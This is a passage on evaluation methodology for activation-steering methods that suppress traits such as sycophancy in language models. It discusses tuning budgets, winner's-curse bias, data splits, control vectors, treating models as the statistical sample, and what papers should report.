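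Researchers can save effort by ranking the layers before testing any. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ranks them using the geometry of the activations. With the most common kind of steering vector, testing only the three top-ranked layers usually came close to the best result from testing all of them, but for survival instinct in a Llama model the result was 0.26 lower on a 0-to-1 scale. This shortcut is fair only if it works about equally well for all the methods and models being compared.

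The tuning budget should depend on whether the goal is to improve a method or to rank several. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) examines tuning in reinforcement learning, which trains systems with rewards. In tasks with continuous actions, most of the improvement came within 25–50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. In tasks with a fixed set of actions, the ranking settled first. A study of suppression methods can check whether its ranking has settled by comparing the order after 25, 50 and 100 settings. If the order is still changing, the search was too short to compare the methods.

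### When better tuning changed a ranking

The AxBench results show how a ranking can depend on how carefully one method is applied. Each method had to make the model's answers include a concept, and was given a score from 0 to 2 that combined concept, relevance and fluency. SAE features scored lower than ReFT-r1, the benchmark team's own method, which learns a steering vector from labelled examples.

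Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that many of the SAE features were poorly chosen. They amplified each feature, measured how much more likely the model became to produce the words associated with that feature, and kept only the features with a large effect. The table gives the scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
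| SAE features, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, only those with a large effect | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original result | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, original result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

At layer 31, SAE features moved ahead of ReFT-r1. At layer 20 they stayed behind, and prompting remained far ahead at both layers.

Better feature selection explains only part of the change. At layer 31, the SAE score rose by 0.33, but 0.25 of that increase came before Arad and colleagues removed any features. They used a different judge model and a new sample of instructions, and they didn't rerun ReFT-r1 under the same conditions. Removing weak features also removed the concepts paired with them, so the SAE average covers fewer concepts than the ReFT-r1 average. The new ranking may be right, but confirming it would require testing both methods with the same concepts,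 instructions, judge and search.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also improved the SAE results. They relabelled the features using tagged posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and tested 20 strengths for each feature. By their account, the original benchmark had used one strength for all features. On several of the websites, SAE features scored about as high as the benchmark's reported score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, though still below prompting. But prompting also scored higher with the new labels, probably because they were simpler. LoRA might have improved too, but Jørgensen and Hansen didn't test it with the new labels.

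Research on optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's weights during training, gives clearer evidence about poorly tuned baselines. Researchers have claimed that many new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that changing only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW setup made training up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million weights. After they tuned every optimizer thoroughly, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion weights the fastest was only about 1.1 times as fast.

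Tuning reduced the newer optimizers' lead over AdamW, but AdamW still did not come first. Tuning may also have affected the order of the newer optimizers. Wen and colleagues rank Muon ahead of Mars, while another study ranks Mars ahead of Muon. They attribute the disagreement mostly to batch size, the amount of text processed per update, and partly to their own wider search over learning rates. Using the same settings for every optimizer would also have been unfair, because the best weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

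### The best of many noisy results

Even an equal search inflates scores if researchers report the best result on the data they used to find it. Suppose steering has the same effect at every layer, and each measurement has independent, normally distributed noise. On average, the best of 32 layers would exceed the average layer by 2.07 standard errors, and the best of 64 by 2.34. With the standard error of 2.8 points from the earlier example of 300 questions, the best layer would look 5.8 points better than average in the 32-layer model and 6.6 points better in the 64-layer model.

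The deeper model gains 0.8 points only because it has more layers. The bias between methods can be much larger. A method with a single setting gets no such bonus, so in the 64-layer model it would score 6.6 points lower than an equally good method whose layer can be chosen freely.

In practice, the bias is usually smaller because the errors aren't independent. All the layers are tested on the same questions, and neighboring layers respond similarly. If the errors at any two layers had a correlation of 0.75, the bias would be half as large. It also shrinks when one layer is clearly better than the rest, since chance then rarely affects which layer is chosen. Testing the same number of depths in each model makes the bias more similar across models, but removing it requires new data.

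This problem is known as the winner's curse. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tests in eleven models whether the reported score of a tuned system leads to the right verdict on whether tuning beat the default. It judges each verdict against a simulated estimate of how well the whole tuning procedure performs, because the score of one lucky winner is weak evidence of what the procedure would achieve next time.

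### Construction, selection and test data

The standard remedy is to divide the examples into a construction set for building the vector or training the model, a selection set for choosing the layer and strength, and a test set for measuring the final result. Choosing the layer on the construction set would favor layers where the vector fits the wording of those examples. If researchers change a setting after looking at the test set, the test set becomes a second selection set.

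Raj followed this procedure and never made a new choice after a failed test. The capability tests also used separate questions for selection and confirmation, with 1,500 of each for MMLU. The average gain persisted on the test data, and the ranking of the interventions hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.945). The effects were probably large enough that luck had little influence on the choice.

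Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for tuning and for testing. Raj had 68 test questions for corrigibility, where a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 6 points. With very little data, researchers can rotate which examples they use for tuning and which for testing. Jørgensen and Hansen had 20 instructions per feature, so they chose the strength on 15, scored it on the other five, and repeated this until every group of five had been used for testing. They ran the whole procedure ten times with different groups and averaged the scores.

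Choices about the method itself also need to be tested on new data. Jørgensen and Hansen developed their labelling procedure on layer 32 and seven of the eleven websites. They did not tune it on layer 17 or the other four websites, so the results there are better evidence that the procedure works elsewhere. For a suppression method, the equivalent is to develop it on some models and traits and test it on others.

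### Three control vectors

A vector might reduce sycophancy on new data without capturing sycophancy, because almost any disturbance to the model might lower it. Researchers use control vectors to test for this.

- A random direction of equal length shows what a change of the same size does without any information about the trait.
- A vector from shuffled labels uses the same examples as the real vector, but swaps the two answers in each pair with a probability of one half before averaging. Researchers then rescale it to the real vector's length.
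- A random direction matched on off-target KL has its own coefficient, chosen so that it disturbs unrelated predictions as much as the real vector does.

Raj compared CAA with 20 control vectors of each kind at 109 operating points. CAA changed the behaviours by an average of 12.4 points in the intended direction. The last column shows how often CAA's effect beat the top 2.5% of the control vectors' effects.

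| Control | Average effect in the intended direction (points) | Operating points where CAA beat the top 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | 0.1 | 96% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.1 | 72% |
| Random, equal off-target KL | 0.3 | 84% |

The averages near zero are weaker evidence than they seem. A random or shuffled vector is as likely to be drawn as its opposite, so if reversing a vector reverses its effect, the effects cancel in the average even if each one is large. The last column is more informative because it depends on how widely the effects vary. Raj treats it only as a description, though, since 20 vectors are too few to estimate the top 2.5% reliably.

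Raj's averages also combine suppression with amplification. If any disturbance lowered sycophancy by 3 points, it would count as a 3-point success in the suppression tests and a 3-point failure in the amplification tests, and the two would offset each other in the average. A study of suppression should therefore report its controls for suppression alone.

*SteerCheck* tests an anti-sycophancy vector at layer 28 of Qwen3 14B against 320 random directions with the same off-target KL. On average, the random directions had 26.5% of the real vector's effect, so general disturbance could account for about a quarter of the effect in this model.

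### What the controls can attribute

If a vector beats random directions, its direction matters, but other directions might work too. *SteerCheck* compares the effects of 960 control vectors with their cosine similarity to the real vector (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction). The controls were random directions, shuffled vectors and combinations of the activations' eight main directions of variation, all at the same off-target KL.

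| Average cosine with the real vector | Share of the real vector's effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

A vector with a cosine of only 0.30 to the real vector had almost three-quarters of its effect. Testing random directions would miss this, because nearly all of them are close to orthogonal to the real vector. The table covers one behaviour at one layer of one model, so the curve could differ elsewhere.

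Shuffled vectors have the opposite problem, since many of them resemble the real vector. A quarter of those in *SteerCheck* had a cosine above 0.5. Four of the 320 had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had cosines above 0.8. If d_i is the difference between the activations for the two answers in pair i, and u is the direction of the average difference, the typical size of the cosine is about

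A = √(average of (d_i·u)²) / √(average of ‖d_i‖²)

This is high when much of each pair's difference lies along the average direction. Using more pairs doesn't help. Random swaps shorten the average as the number of pairs grows, but rescaling restores its length without changing its direction. For the vector in this test, the formula gives 0.61 and the measured value was 0.58.

A vector that fails to beat its shuffled controls may still be specific to the trait, because some of the controls are nearly identical to it. This may also be why CAA beat the shuffled vectors least often in Raj's study. Researchers should report the cosines between the vector and its controls with the result.

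The number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. If none of B control vectors matches the real one, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), the smallest possible. With 20 controls, that is 0.048. Testing against three kinds of control at once requires a correction that multiplies the smallest p-value by three, so reaching a threshold of 0.01 takes about 300 vectors of each kind.

Control vectors cannot detect a method that makes the model contradict every user. *SteerCheck* tests for this with pairs of prompts about the same fact, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. It uses two scoring methods on Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering raised the score of the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered that score when the user was right, which suggests general opposition to the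 user. In human ratings of written answers, however, steering made DeepSeek state the correct fact 17 points more often when the user was wrong and no less often when the user was right, while Qwen hardly changed.

Methods that don't use vectors need equivalent controls. Researchers can disable the same number of randomly chosen attention heads, or randomly chosen experts that receive the same share of routing weight. For fine-tuning, they can train on the same pairs of answers after randomly swapping which answer is preferred.

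### Models as the sample

Testing a method on more questions makes the result more precise for the models in the study, but it doesn't show how the method would do in other models. The sample for a claim about other models is the set of models tested.

Suppose method A suppresses a trait by 8 points more than method B in one model and 6 points more in another, but 3 points less in a third. The average advantage is 3.7 points. The standard deviation of the three values is 5.9, so the standard error is 5.9/√3, or 3.4. With only three models, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction, from about −11 to 18 points. These results don't show whether A would be better in a typical model.

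Treating all the questions as one large sample would hide this. If each model's result has a standard error of 3 points from question sampling, the pooled average has a standard error of only 1.7 and an interval from 0.3 to 7.1. That interval excludes zero, but it describes only the average for these three models.

More questions would help little, because even without any noise from the questions, the standard deviation between the models would be about 5 points and the interval would run from about −9 to 16. Adding models would help much more, and a total of about 13 would be enough for the interval to exclude zero if the average and the standard deviation stayed the same.

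In Raj's results, the average effect across all 109 operating points is 12.4 points, with a 95% interval of 10.5 to 14.4. The averages for the four models are 16.8 in Llama 2, 8.8 in Llama 3.1, 16.3 in Mistral and 8.1 in Qwen2.5. Recalculating with the models as the sample widens the interval to about 5 to 20 points. It still excludes zero, so CAA would probably work in similar models, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

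This calculation assumes that the models are independent and representative of the models the claim is about. Qwen3 models of different sizes share a developer and much of their design, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models. For the same reason, *SteerCheck* doesn't count results from two generations of Qwen as independent confirmation.

Claims about architectures need several models of each type. One mixture-of-experts model and one dense model differ in training data, size and developer as well as in architecture, and testing more prompts cannot separate the effects of these differences.

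### When the better method depends on the model

The advantages of 8, 6 and −3 points may reflect a method-by-model interaction, which means that the difference between two methods varies from model to model. For model j,

advantage in model j = average advantage + interaction in model j + noise

If the true advantage were the same in all three models and each result had a standard error of 3 points, differences this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. An interaction is therefore likely. But the third model's result of −3 is only one standard error below zero, so it is weak evidence that A is worse than B in that model.

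An interaction matters most when it changes which method is better. If A leads by 8 points in one model and 2 in another, choosing A is right in both. If A leads by 8 in one and trails by 8 in the other, the average difference of zero describes neither model, and the useful result is that the choice depends on the model.

Before attributing an interaction to architecture, researchers should rule out a floor effect and a search that stopped at the edge of its range in one model. If the interaction remains, they can test whether it recurs in other models of the same type.

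### What a paper should report

A reader needs the following information to judge a comparison or repeat it:

- the exact version and numerical precision of each model, and how the paper counts layers
- the layers, components and token positions that each method changes
- every setting tested for each method in each model, including the baselines, with the search procedure, compute and number of labelled examples
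- the chosen layer and strength, in both raw and relative units, and whether either was at the edge of the tested range
- the size of each data set and which decisions depended on it
- the trait rate, capability loss and share of incoherent answers at every strength, along with the unaltered model's scores
- the number of control vectors, the range of their effects when suppressing the trait, and their cosines with the real vector
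- the result for each model separately, with an interval based on the questions
- for claims about other models, an interval based on the models and the number of model families
- any runs, prompts or models left out, and the reason
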